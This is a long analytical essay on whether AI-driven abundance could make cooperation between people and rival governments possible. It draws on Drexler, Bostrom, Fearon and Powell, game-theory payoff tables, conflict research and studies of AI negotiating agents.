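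A person exposed to a risk should be compensated whether or not she is ever harmed, because nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues call this general idea the Risk Compensation Principle. They caution that charging people for every risk they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, would discourage useful experiments.

The girl can't give informed consent today, but someone could explain the matter to her or to her parents. Nobody can consult people who don't exist yet, and it is hard even to say what would make them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century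 or two, everyone alive may be someone who wouldn't have existed without it.

Suppose the present generation can conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, people in two centuries will have an income of 100. If it uses them up, it will live better, and the people alive in two centuries will have 60, which is still enough for a life worth living. Conservation wouldn't have made those people richer, because they would never have been born. Using up the resources therefore benefits people now and makes nobody worse off than they would have been. The non-identity problem is that this choice is a Pareto improvement, yet it seems clearly wrong to many people.

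Parfit concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the people with 60 are the same people who would have had 100. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The rule is sensible, but it requires comparing the lives of different people, which the Pareto criterion was designed to avoid. It also doesn't cover policies that change how many people will exist.

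The problem matters for how fast to develop AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care about their own survival may want it soon, because it might lead to treatments that greatly extend their lives. Suppose a fast path brings these treatments in ten years with a 5 per cent risk of human extinction, and a slow path brings them in eighty years with a 1 per cent risk. Almost every adult alive today might prefer the fast path, because they would die before the slow path produced the treatments. But most of the people who would miss out on life because of the extra risk have not been born, and never will be if humanity dies out. A standard based only on the preferences of people alive today counts their loss only to the extent that living people care about them.

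### Animals and digital minds

Animals exist now and can be harmed in the ordinary sense, but they can't agree to anything. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. In a moral trade, a hen's suffering counts only if someone like Bram is willing to give something up to prevent it. If the hen herself is a stakeholder, a future in which farms treat her successors just as badly isn't better for "almost everyone", no matter how much richer people become.

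Observers can learn a good deal about what hens avoid and seek out, and a guardian could speak for them, as one does for a baby. The non-identity problem arises here too, because most farm hens would not exist without the farms. But that is a defence of farming only if their lives are worth living. On most views, it is bad to create an animal whose life contains far more suffering than good.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that could have experiences or interests, would be even harder to include. Researchers disagree about whether any exist yet. Bostrom and colleagues want the governance of AI to take account of "beings of all kinds" whose interests it may affect. They also warn that competition could weaken any protection, because a country that banned the mistreatment of digital workers would lose business to countries that allowed it.

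Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources humanity could eventually reach might support about 10<sup>35</sup> human lives, or at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital minds. In a future with that many digital minds, "almost everyone" would be digital, and all eight billion people alive today could lose everything without noticeably changing the percentage of beings who were better off.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this difficulty in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They suggest that digital minds could have far stronger claims to resources than people do, either because of their numbers or because each could gain much more wellbeing from the same resources. They think that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

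Designers could also choose what a digital mind wants. Suppose a company makes a million copies of a worker that it has trained to love its job and want no pay. Every copy prefers this arrangement, and none would exist without it, so it passes the Pareto test. If the copies could vote, the company could win elections by making more of them. Their consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them, because the company designed their wishes. A Paretotopian standard that included digital minds would therefore need rules about how people may create them.

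### What "almost everyone" allows

Drexler's definition sets no limit on how many people may lose or how much they may lose. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed 800,000 people, at a time when the United Kingdom had a population of about 24 million. The enslaved people made up about 3 per cent of the two groups combined, so a future could have been much better for the other 97 per cent while leaving all 800,000 in slavery.

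It also matters whether people know in advance who will lose. If a new vaccine will kill one person in a million and save thousands, everyone may sensibly accept the risk, because nobody knows who will be unlucky. But a government that picks out a small minority and sacrifices it for the rest can't appeal to that minority's consent, even if it harms no more people than the vaccine does.

Yet "almost" can't be dropped, since a single slave owner could then block abolition. A better rule would depend on what people stand to lose. It might allow someone to lose rank, or power over others, but forbid any plan that deprived a minority of their lives, their liberty or a decent living. The few who lose could then include slave owners but not enslaved people. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that individuals keep control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights. They note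 that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives.

Abundance would make the material part of this rule affordable. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of GDP would give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent health care. The income alone would require a world economy more than 50 times the size of today's, which is far less than a thousandfold expansion. In a world that rich, people would remain poor only if others chose not to help them.

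But the rule itself is a moral judgement about which losses matter most. It can't be derived from any list of preferences, and slave owners would have rejected it.

### Wanting less because one has little

Some losses don't appear in people's preferences. Sen points out that poor or oppressed people often come to terms with their situation, take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they can't have. In a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine, widows hardly ever reported being in indifferent health, while widowers often did. People in Indian states with poor schools and health care likewise tend to report less illness than people in states with good ones, such as Kerala. People who have never had a doctor may not know that they are ill, or may not think it worth mentioning.

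A plan for the future that relied on such reports would offer the widows too little. They might gladly accept a small improvement, and a planner could then count them among those who strongly prefer the new arrangement. They might even oppose a change that would give them more freedom, because they have learned to think of their position as natural.

Ignoring what people say they want is also dangerous, because someone else must then decide what they ought to want. Colonial governments often justified their rule this way. Sen's alternative is to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, stay healthy or leave a bad marriage. A planner can check many of these without guessing at anyone's state of mind, although people will still disagree about which matter most.

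Asking people after the change would not help either, because a government with advanced AI might be able to persuade its citizens to love whatever it had done to them. Relying on the preferences of people alive today, as Drexler does, at least prevents future rulers from manufacturing approval. This works best if those people can first learn what they have been missing. A widow who has seen a doctor, learned to read and met women who live differently may still prefer her old life, but her preference would then deserve much more weight.

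## War, mutual fear and the dangerous period before abundance

Two governments can agree that a shared economic boom would benefit them both and still go to war. War destroys what the two sides could have divided, so both would usually have preferred some settlement. In a survey of the theory of war, Baliga and Sjostrom quote a 1985 remark that both sides would be better off if the expected loser paid off the expected winner and nobody fought.

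One explanation for why they fight anyway is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations threaten the other and provoke an arms race. No world police force protects states from their neighbours, so state A buys missiles in case state B attacks. B can't be sure what the missiles are for, so it buys its own, which seems to confirm A's fears. Both end up poorer and less safe, even if neither wanted anything the other had.

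A larger total doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier model, A tried to take 90 per cent because it wanted more. Here it arms because of what B might do, and growth gives B more to spend on weapons.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Walls, for example, protect a country without threatening its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when a weapon favours the attacker and looks the same whatever its owner intends. Some uses of AI come close to this. For example, a system that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can find the same flaws in a rival's.

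### Drexler's payoff table

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) puts the choice facing two great powers, A and B, into a table. Each can cooperate by aiming for a stable defence, or seek domination through superior offensive weapons. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

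Cooperation is worth almost as much as victory because, when resources are enormous, a larger share adds little. The question marks stand for a race that somebody might win outright, though nobody knows who. Drexler writes that informed, rational states that had confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. He thinks states don't consider cooperating because they believe a stable defence is impossible.

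The numbers in the table don't support the first of these claims. If each side has an even chance of winning the race, ±100 averages out at 0. When B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. When B seeks domination, A gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by joining the race. Seeking domination is therefore each side's best move whatever the other does. Both end up with 0 when they could have had 95, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

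Making the race more frightening doesn't help, since even an average of −90 is better than a certain −100. More wealth doesn't help either, because 99 is still less than 100. And if A is confident that B will cooperate, A can be confident of getting the 100.

### What a working defence would change

The table assumes that an attack on a cooperative rival always succeeds. Suppose instead that the rival has defences that make the attack fail with probability q, and that failure leaves the attacker with −100. The attack is then worth 100 − 200q on average. If q exceeds 2.5 per cent, this is less than the 95 from cooperating, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation.

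Abundance keeps this figure low. If cooperation were worth only 50, the defence would have to work more than 25 per cent of the time. Wealth can't remove the temptation to attack a defenceless rival, but it means weaker defences are enough to deter an attack. Drexler says in a footnote that his numbers cover only material welfare and may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. A government that valued domination at 150 would be tempted to attack until q reached 22 per cent.

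Fear is harder to remove than temptation. When q is small, A usually loses if it cooperates and B attacks. If A keeps its 95 whenever the attack fails, cooperating against an aggressor is worth −100 + 195q, and joining the race is better until q exceeds 51 per cent. When q is between 2.5 and 51 per cent, mutual cooperation and a mutual race are both stable, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

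| Chance that an attack fails | Value to A of attacking a cooperative B | Value to A of cooperating if B attacks | How sure A must be that B will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −100 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 5% | 90 | −90 | 95% |
| 10% | 80 | −81 | 84% |
| 25% | 50 | −51 | 53% |
| 40% | 20 | −22 | 23% |
| 55% | −10 | 7 | No confidence needed |

Game theorists call the middle rows a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to talk their way to the better outcome if this were their only problem. But talk may not settle much here. When q is 10 per cent, a government that plans to attack gets 80 if its rival cooperates and 0 if its rival races, so it too would promise peace, and A therefore needs to see what B is building.

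### Can defence be made to prevail?

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) proposes reaching defensive stability, in which attack is no longer worthwhile, by building far more defensive systems than offensive ones. AI-run industry could produce defensive systems on an enormous scale while inspectors confirmed that nobody was doing the same with offensive ones. He thinks the usual question of whether a technology favours defence is misleading, because it assumes that each side has similar amounts of offensive and defensive systems.

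Interceptors that are nearly useless alone can be effective in large numbers. If each one stops a missile only 1 per cent of the time, a thousand of them would all miss only about once in 23,000 attempts, provided their failures are independent. If they all run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may get past every one of them.

The proposal also needs an agreement before it can work, since the factories that make interceptors could make missiles too. Defences can also make it safer to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with good defences might strike first without fearing retaliation. If one side finishes its defences a year before the other, the other has reason to fear an attack during that year. Drexler therefore wants the two sides to deploy defences together, which requires each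 to know how far the other has progressed.

Some weapons are hard to intercept. Drexler considers an engineered pandemic that nobody could stop once it had started, and answers that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He calls it a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Positioning them is the hard part, because monitoring every laboratory in the world would take powers that a government could easily abuse. Drexler acknowledges that the idea immediately suggests dystopian prospects. Ferguson (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calling AI's potential effects on arms control increasingly worrisome.

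### Inspection that keeps most secrets

States have good reason to hide their weapons, since an inspector who sees everything also learns what to target. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler 2024) proposes structured transparency, which means designing a monitoring system to reveal certain facts and conceal the rest. The designers can limit the number and kind of questions inspectors may ask, remove identifying details, or delay answers until they are no longer useful to an attacker. They can also require several keyholders to agree before the system reveals more.

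The United States and the Soviet Union set precedents by letting each other inspect missile sites under agreed limits and by leaving the contents of their silos visible to satellites so that each could count the other's missiles.

An AI program that both sides had examined might search all of A's computing records and report to B only whether A had broken an agreed limit. The online essay *Defense-favoured coordination* similarly suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries for information that is currently too sensitive to bring into negotiations.

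Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as unsolved problems, and all three look harder for AI than for missiles. Missile silos are large and fixed in place, while anyone with the right access can copy an AI model onto another machine. The inspection system could also be hacked. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation discovered in 2023 that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. A government that missed intruders in its own networks will find it hard to trust a report from a rival's networks.

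He expects AI to help by writing programs along with mathematical proofs that they work as specified. A proof can rule out many flaws in a program, but it can't show that every computer in the country is connected to that program.

### Fighting because the other side is getting stronger

The security dilemma usually involves doubt about what a rival wants. Fearon showed that states may also fight when they understand each other perfectly. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again might deter cheating in trade, but it doesn't here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

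Fearon considers preventive war a more common danger. It arises from a commitment problem when one side is gaining strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for it. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year and care about the distant future almost as much as the present. B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only 30 per cent once A has built better AI. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest.

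Fighting now is worth 48 a year to B, which is 60 per cent of 80. If B waits, A will accept no less than the 56 a year it can then expect from a war, which leaves at most 44 for B. B therefore attacks. But a war today is worth only 32 to A and 48 to B, so both would prefer a permanent split of 50 each. A would gladly promise this today, but it could demand more once it was stronger.

In this model, B attacks when the shift in power, multiplied by the fraction of income that survives a war, is larger than the fraction a war destroys. If a war would destroy half of income, no shift is large enough. If it would destroy 5 per cent, B attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about five percentage points.

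Fear of nuclear war can therefore deter an all-out preventive attack without deterring more limited ones. Drexler gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse could disable data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly harming people. The attacker might gamble that its rival would retaliate in kind but not escalate further.

Whether the prospect of abundance makes B more patient depends on what the war would destroy. If war would end the boom, B would give up nearly everything by fighting. But if it would destroy 20 of today's 100 and the winner could still grow a thousandfold afterward, the damage is trivial compared with the prize, and even a small shift in power could be worth fighting over.

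B has somewhat less reason to attack if each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. Suppose a war destroys nothing and leaves the winner with 90 per cent of the total and the loser with 10. If every unit is worth the same, fighting now is worth as much to B as a guaranteed 58 per cent, while waiting would bring it only 34. With logarithmic utility, B would accept a guaranteed 37 per cent to avoid fighting. Waiting would then bring it between 19 and 53 per cent, depending on each side's bargaining power, so B might still attack if it expected A to dictate the terms.

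Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

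The rising side can reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, a practice known as compensation. The equivalent for a country ahead in AI might be to share computing power or slow down until others caught up.

But sharing sources of power causes its own problems. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. Ada can give Cleo a sack of grain without becoming easier to rob, but a state that gives up advanced chips may be weaker in every later negotiation. Powell finds that such concessions needn't lead to war if they change the balance of power gradually. The danger comes from a sudden jump, which a breakthrough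 in AI might bring.

Rising states also sometimes fight rather than wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) say the models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state should keep the peace while it grows stronger. But Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak and rising states that fought.

### When a more important future makes war more likely

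The future can give rivals a reason to fight even when neither is in decline. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) modelled rivals whose gains today improve their prospects later. Settling lets them share what exists now, while winning a war can bring a permanent advantage whose rewards compound. In their model, war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

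McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related idea on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs of players competed for 100 points a round, and each player had to spend 30 on what amounted to arms. If both chose to settle, each took half of the 100 points and was left with 20 after spending on arms. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 of the 100 points and a random draw decided who got the rest. After spending on arms, the winner was up 40 and the loser was down 30. The winner then got all 100 points in every later round, and neither player spent anything on arms again.

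| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Fighting is the better choice in the longer games because it ends spending on arms. Each player loses an average of 15 points by fighting in the first round, but saves 30 in every round after that. A larger prize in later rounds would not change this for players who just add up their points, since half of the prize is worth as much to them as an even chance at all of it. Their incentive to fight would grow if spending on arms grew too. If the later prize rose to 10,000 and arms to 3,000 each, a player would still lose 15 points at the start by fighting but would save 3,000 in every later round.

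Abundance is therefore dangerous in this model if rivals spend a fixed share of their wealth on weapons. Cheap defences would make peace easier to keep. If arms cost only 5 a round, fighting would be profitable only if players expected more than three further rounds. Players who valued extra wealth less as they grew richer would also have more reason to settle, because they wouldn't want to stake everything on a coin toss. The students were playing for about $30 each, so the experiment is weak evidence about gambles with a country's survival.

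The experiment also favours war by assuming that a fight destroys 30 points however heavily the players have armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, a paper that builds on an earlier version of the experiment, argues that it is more reasonable to let destruction grow with armament, and shows that this makes cooperation more likely. The paper's assumption fits nuclear weapons well, but is less suited to an attack on computers that cripples a rival and leaves its cities standing.

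### Coffee, oil and civil war in Colombia

Nobody can observe how states behave before a thousandfold expansion, but researchers have studied whether smaller windfalls reduce or worsen conflict. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas compared municipalities during Colombia's civil war. They found that violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee when the world price of coffee collapsed in the late 1990s, and more in those that produced oil when the price of oil rose.

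Their explanation is that coffee and oil enrich different people. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher price raises wages and makes joining an armed group less attractive. Oil production employs few people but brings large revenues that armed groups can steal or extort. Greater wealth can therefore either discourage or encourage fighting.

Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin found the same pattern more widely in a 2021 meta-analysis of 46 natural experiments. On average, changes in commodity prices had no effect on civil conflict. Higher prices for labour-intensive farm products reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up and carry off increased it.

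An economy run by machines looks more like oil than coffee, because its income would come from data centres, power stations and robot factories and would hardly depend on wages. A conqueror who seizes a factory today also needs its engineers to stay and cooperate, but an automated factory might work just as well for a new owner. An equal dividend would help by giving ordinary people an income they could lose in a war, though a government could still be tempted to seize its neighbour's machines.

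These findings concern armed groups within countries and ordinary price changes, so they can't refute a claim about great powers and far larger gains. But they are evidence against any general rule that more wealth brings more peace.

### The last scramble

Hopeful accounts of abundance tend to focus on life after it arrives rather than the years just before, when AI would be advancing quickly, inspection systems would be unfinished, and nobody would yet have settled who would own what. Drexler's argument requires governments to see abundance coming, but a government that did would have an unusually good reason to secure its position first, and this could set off a last scramble among governments.

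The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's reasoning to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND and Perry World House, 2025) includes debate over whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AI matches human abilities or in the race itself.

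Drexler answers that nobody can be confident of winning. New algorithms may overturn a lead in computing power, rivals may have secret programmes or stolen designs, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in their first real war. In his payoff table, attacking a cooperative rival is worthwhile only for a government at least 97.5 per cent sure of success. Uncertainty could thus deter an attack before any defences exist. Fearon gives this some support, pointing out that technology which makes total victory and total defeat more likely can discourage war between states that care most about survival.

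But uncertainty about a rival's weapons may also lead a government to build more of its own to be safe. Drexler himself says in *Coercive Cooperation* that under deep uncertainty, seeking deterrence becomes indistinguishable in practice from seeking superiority. Governments also don't always wait for good odds before they attack. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once, and Japan did attack.

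An article in Time compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that another, Bob, might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. He will hold back out of doubt about the ice only if he expects Bob to do the same.

The uncertainty about who would win may also end too soon. Drexler concedes that a side that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing the race might strike, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He expects AI to bring secure software first, then structured transparency, then vast productive capacity, and finally large-scale defences. His answer works only if no side becomes confident of victory or defeat before those defences are in place. He also accepts that rivals may keep racing for now and turn to defence late, so they could be most heavily armed during the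 most dangerous years.

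## How parties find and conclude agreements

Suppose Cleo would sell her cart for anything above five sacks of grain, and Ada would pay up to eight. A sale at six would leave both better off, and neither has reason to fear the other. The sale may still not happen, because Ada may never learn that the cart is for sale, or the two may haggle until the harvest is over and she no longer needs it. Rival governments can miss good agreements for the same two reasons, even if neither has to fear attack by the other.

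### Options that officials don't take seriously

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler separated "realistic" technologies, which physics and engineering allow, from "credible" ones, which policymakers are willing to discuss. He said the two sets didn't overlap. An official who fears ridicule won't propose a realistic option, however good it is.

He therefore wanted unofficial talks to start from milder versions of the same prospects. They would discuss large-scale automation rather than production near physical limits, asteroid mining rather than the resources of the solar system, and a better defence rather than a perfect one. Ministers would then have a draft agreement ready when reality gave existing policy what he called "a hard shove", and each would know that the others knew of it. This shared knowledge matters because a government that believes in abundance but thinks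 its rival doesn't will still expect the rival to grab what it can.

Milder expansion scenarios could provide much of the case for sharing, because most of the fall in break-even risk comes well before a thousandfold expansion. A minister can therefore see most of that case without expecting starships to be built.

The argument is weakest where it relies on a sudden advance in AI to push parties toward agreement. Such an advance might discredit business as usual, but it wouldn't determine what came next. Some ministers would turn to the draft agreement, and others would conclude that the race was now worth winning. In July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy "Winning the Race". In the same week China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither government offered a way to divide the gains.

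### Pressing a rival towards its own benefit

Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation" for cases where one government (A) sees an arrangement that would benefit both sides and another (B) doesn't, so A puts pressure on B to accept it. B might resist because its officials don't know that a stable defence is possible, its armed forces are organised around winning, or it fears that A will exploit any restraint. A can still expect some of B's analysts to agree with A. B's arms manufacturers needn't lose out either, since they could build defences instead.

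Drexler wants A to rely on warnings more than threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to do harm that the speaker would otherwise have no reason to do, such as "if you build more missiles, we'll sink your ships." A warning describes what the speaker would do anyway, such as "if you build more missiles, we'll build more interceptors." The main warning would be that an uncontrolled arms race could destroy both countries.

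Ordinary coercers also tell their victims that submission is good for them, so B needs evidence that doesn't depend on A's word. B can check whether the terms bind both sides equally tightly, and whether A accepts the same pressure in return, as Drexler says it should. It can ask its own experts whether the proposed defences would work. The best evidence would be A giving up weapons useful for conquest, but A endangers itself if it gives up many of them before B responds.

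Drexler adds that if B understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and A would naturally arm further. But A learns less from a refusal if peaceful governments often refuse too. Suppose A thinks B is as likely to be hostile as peaceful, and that a hostile government would refuse nine times in ten. A refusal then raises the chance that B is hostile to 90 per cent if a peaceful government would refuse one time in ten, but only to 60 per cent if doubt and distrust would make it refuse six times in ten. Drexler's list of obstacles suggests that many peaceful governments would refuse, so A could arm against one that was merely sceptical.

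### People who expect every gain to be someone's loss

Politicians also have to persuade voters, many of whom doubt that both sides can gain. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents. They asked whether one side's gains tend to come at the other's expense in four cases: citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, ethnic groups, and income classes. People who believed this about one case tended to believe it about the others. They also more often supported redistribution, affirmative action and limits on immigration, and these differences appeared within both parties.

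Zero-sum thinking seems to follow experience. It was weaker among people whose families had moved up the income ranking, and among immigrants and their descendants. It was stronger among people with enslaved ancestors, which fits the history, since slave owners got rich at the expense of the people they enslaved.

In data from 72 countries, Chinoy and colleagues also found that people who lived through faster economic growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms later in life. This is a correlation, but it suggests that children who grow up during an AI boom might find cooperation more natural. That would be too late for Drexler's purpose, because governments would have to agree before the boom, and their ministers grew up decades earlier.

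### What it costs to make a deal

Suppose smoke from a factory does $20 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, and a filter would cost $100,000. The residents could buy the filter and still be $100,000 better off together. But if learning about the problem, meeting and agreeing takes $12 worth of each resident's time, the talks would cost $120,000, more than the residents would gain, so nobody starts them. If the same work cost 12 cents per resident, the total would be $1,200 and the deal would be worth making.

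Economists call these transaction costs, and Ammann sorts them into four kinds. The residents need information about what the smoke does and whom it affects. They need to deliberate about how much clean air is worth to them, which is harder for a country than for a person because its citizens disagree. They have to bargain over who pays what. Someone also has to monitor the factory and enforce the agreement.

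Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, expects personal AI agents to make nearly all of this easy. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines a parent's agent that charges diesel trucks a high fee to enter the street because the child has asthma. A truck's agent then pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop their fees to let her through. The agents of 10,000 residents could also form a group instantly and quote a factory a single price for its smoke.

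Ammann shares much of this hope but thinks agents alone won't be enough. An agent can negotiate for a filter, but it needs a tamper-evident sensor to know whether the filter is running. A reader added that people would also need a service to put them in touch before their agents could bargain.

Making bargaining easier also doesn't settle who should pay. The residents buy the filter if the factory has a right to pollute, and the factory buys it if the residents have a right to clean air. Krier leaves existing law and democratic politics to decide such rights, and relies on courts to enforce the deals. Governments have no legislature or court above them to do this, and he mentions disputes between states only as something agents might help with one day. He also excludes weapons that could threaten civilisation, because he thinks the state must ban them rather than let anyone set a price for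 them.

### How AI agents negotiate so far

AI agents can already conduct many negotiations with little human effort. In the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another.

A user's choice of bargaining agent can cost them money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models generally bargained better over prices, and that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The study's measure of bargaining success varied by only 2.6 per cent between buyers when the old model GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 per cent between sellers when it was the buyer.

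But a more capable model doesn't always get more for its user. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over goods that the buyer would resell. When the resale price was high, GPT-5.2 as a buyer split the gain more evenly with the seller than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did, so GPT-4o-mini earned more for its side. Patience also affected the split. At the high resale price, patient buyers facing impatient sellers took 75.5 per cent of the gain, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers took 37.4 per cent. Someone who needs cash quickly would still be at a disadvantage if an AI agent negotiated for them.

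*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gives some reason to doubt Krier's expectation that agents will be free of human biases and irrational decisions. When researchers assigned emotions to AI negotiators, the buyer's emotion mainly affected whether the talks ended in acceptance, rejection or deadlock, while the seller's affected how it made concessions. All of these experiments concern commercial deals, where the worst result is a bad price or a lost sale.

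Rich parties may also be able to buy better representation. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, which should keep agents cheap. But if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, though they expect the benefit of extra computing power to diminish eventually. Krier suggests vouchers for people who can't afford a good agent, but nobody would issue vouchers to a small state negotiating with one that owned most of the world's data centres.

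Easy communication can also clog a market. If an agent can write a tailored job application for a few cents, everyone can apply everywhere. An employer who used to read 50 letters might then get 5,000, and a careful letter would no longer show that its sender especially wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond by charging for some messages, which would restore part of the deterrent that agents removed. Diplomats could face the same problem, since a draft treaty that took no effort to write is weak evidence that a government is serious about it.

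### When each side hides what it would accept

Even two perfect negotiators can fail to agree on the sale of a cart. Suppose Ada is considering buying Cleo's cart. Each knows only their own value for it, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 sacks. Both secretly write down a price. If Ada's offer is at least as high as Cleo's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

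If both wrote their true values, every worthwhile sale would go ahead. But Ada can lower the price by offering less than the cart is worth to her, and Cleo can raise it by asking for more than it is worth to her. In the standard solution to this game, they trade only if the cart is worth at least three sacks more to Ada than to Cleo. If it is worth five sacks to Cleo and seven to Ada, Cleo asks for 6.33 and Ada offers 5.67, so there is no sale and they miss out on a gain of two sacks. A sale would be worthwhile in half of all cases, but it happens in only 28 per cent.

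In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no change of rules can fully solve this problem. When each side's value is private and neither can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile, no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale while also leaving both sides free to walk away and requiring no outside money. For example, an organiser could charge Ada the price Cleo names and pay Cleo the price Ada names. Neither could then gain by lying, because neither sets her own price. But if Cleo's value is five sacks and Ada's is seven, Ada pays five, Cleo receives seven, and the organiser has to supply the other two.

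Krier's plan for a neighbourhood has a similar problem. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept from a developer, and software turns the answers into a single offer with a common price. Krier says exaggerating wouldn't raise anyone's payment. But if every owner has to agree, the common price must satisfy the most demanding one, who can raise it by exaggerating. He also suggests taxing people on the values they claim, which would discourage exaggeration.

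The theorem still applies to smarter agents, because they can also be better at hiding what their users would accept. Larger gains from a deal can help more. If everyone knows that the cart is worth at most four sacks to Cleo and at least eight to Ada, a fixed price of six always works, and neither has to reveal exactly what the cart is worth to them. If two governments both know that half of a joint boom would leave each far better off than it would be alone, they can accept half without learning each other's limits. The problem returns if one of them might do very well without a deal, since only that government knows how well.

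### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

Two governments might also disagree about what AI will do and still want to build a system together. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs. Critch proved that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight can leave both owners worse off, by their own expectations, than letting the weights shift towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

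In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always gives their interests equal weight, it cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. Suppose instead that the weights start equal but shift toward whoever predicted better. If the cake looks red, the robot counts Alice's interests nine times as much as Bob's, because she gave that result nine times the probability he did, and it gives her the whole cake. If the cake looks green, Bob gets all of it. Each expects 90 per cent of 30, or 27, so both prefer this to the 20 they would get from an even split.

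A government that expects AI to transform the economy within ten years could make a bet with one that doesn't, agreeing that whichever proves right will get more say over a joint project. Each would expect to win, so the bet might help them reach an agreement.

In the end, one of the two gets 30 and the other gets nothing, although halving the cake would have given them 40 in total. They agree because they hold opposite beliefs, as the villagers did when they voted for the road. The loser also has the most reason to break the agreement just when the machine starts to act in the other side's favour.

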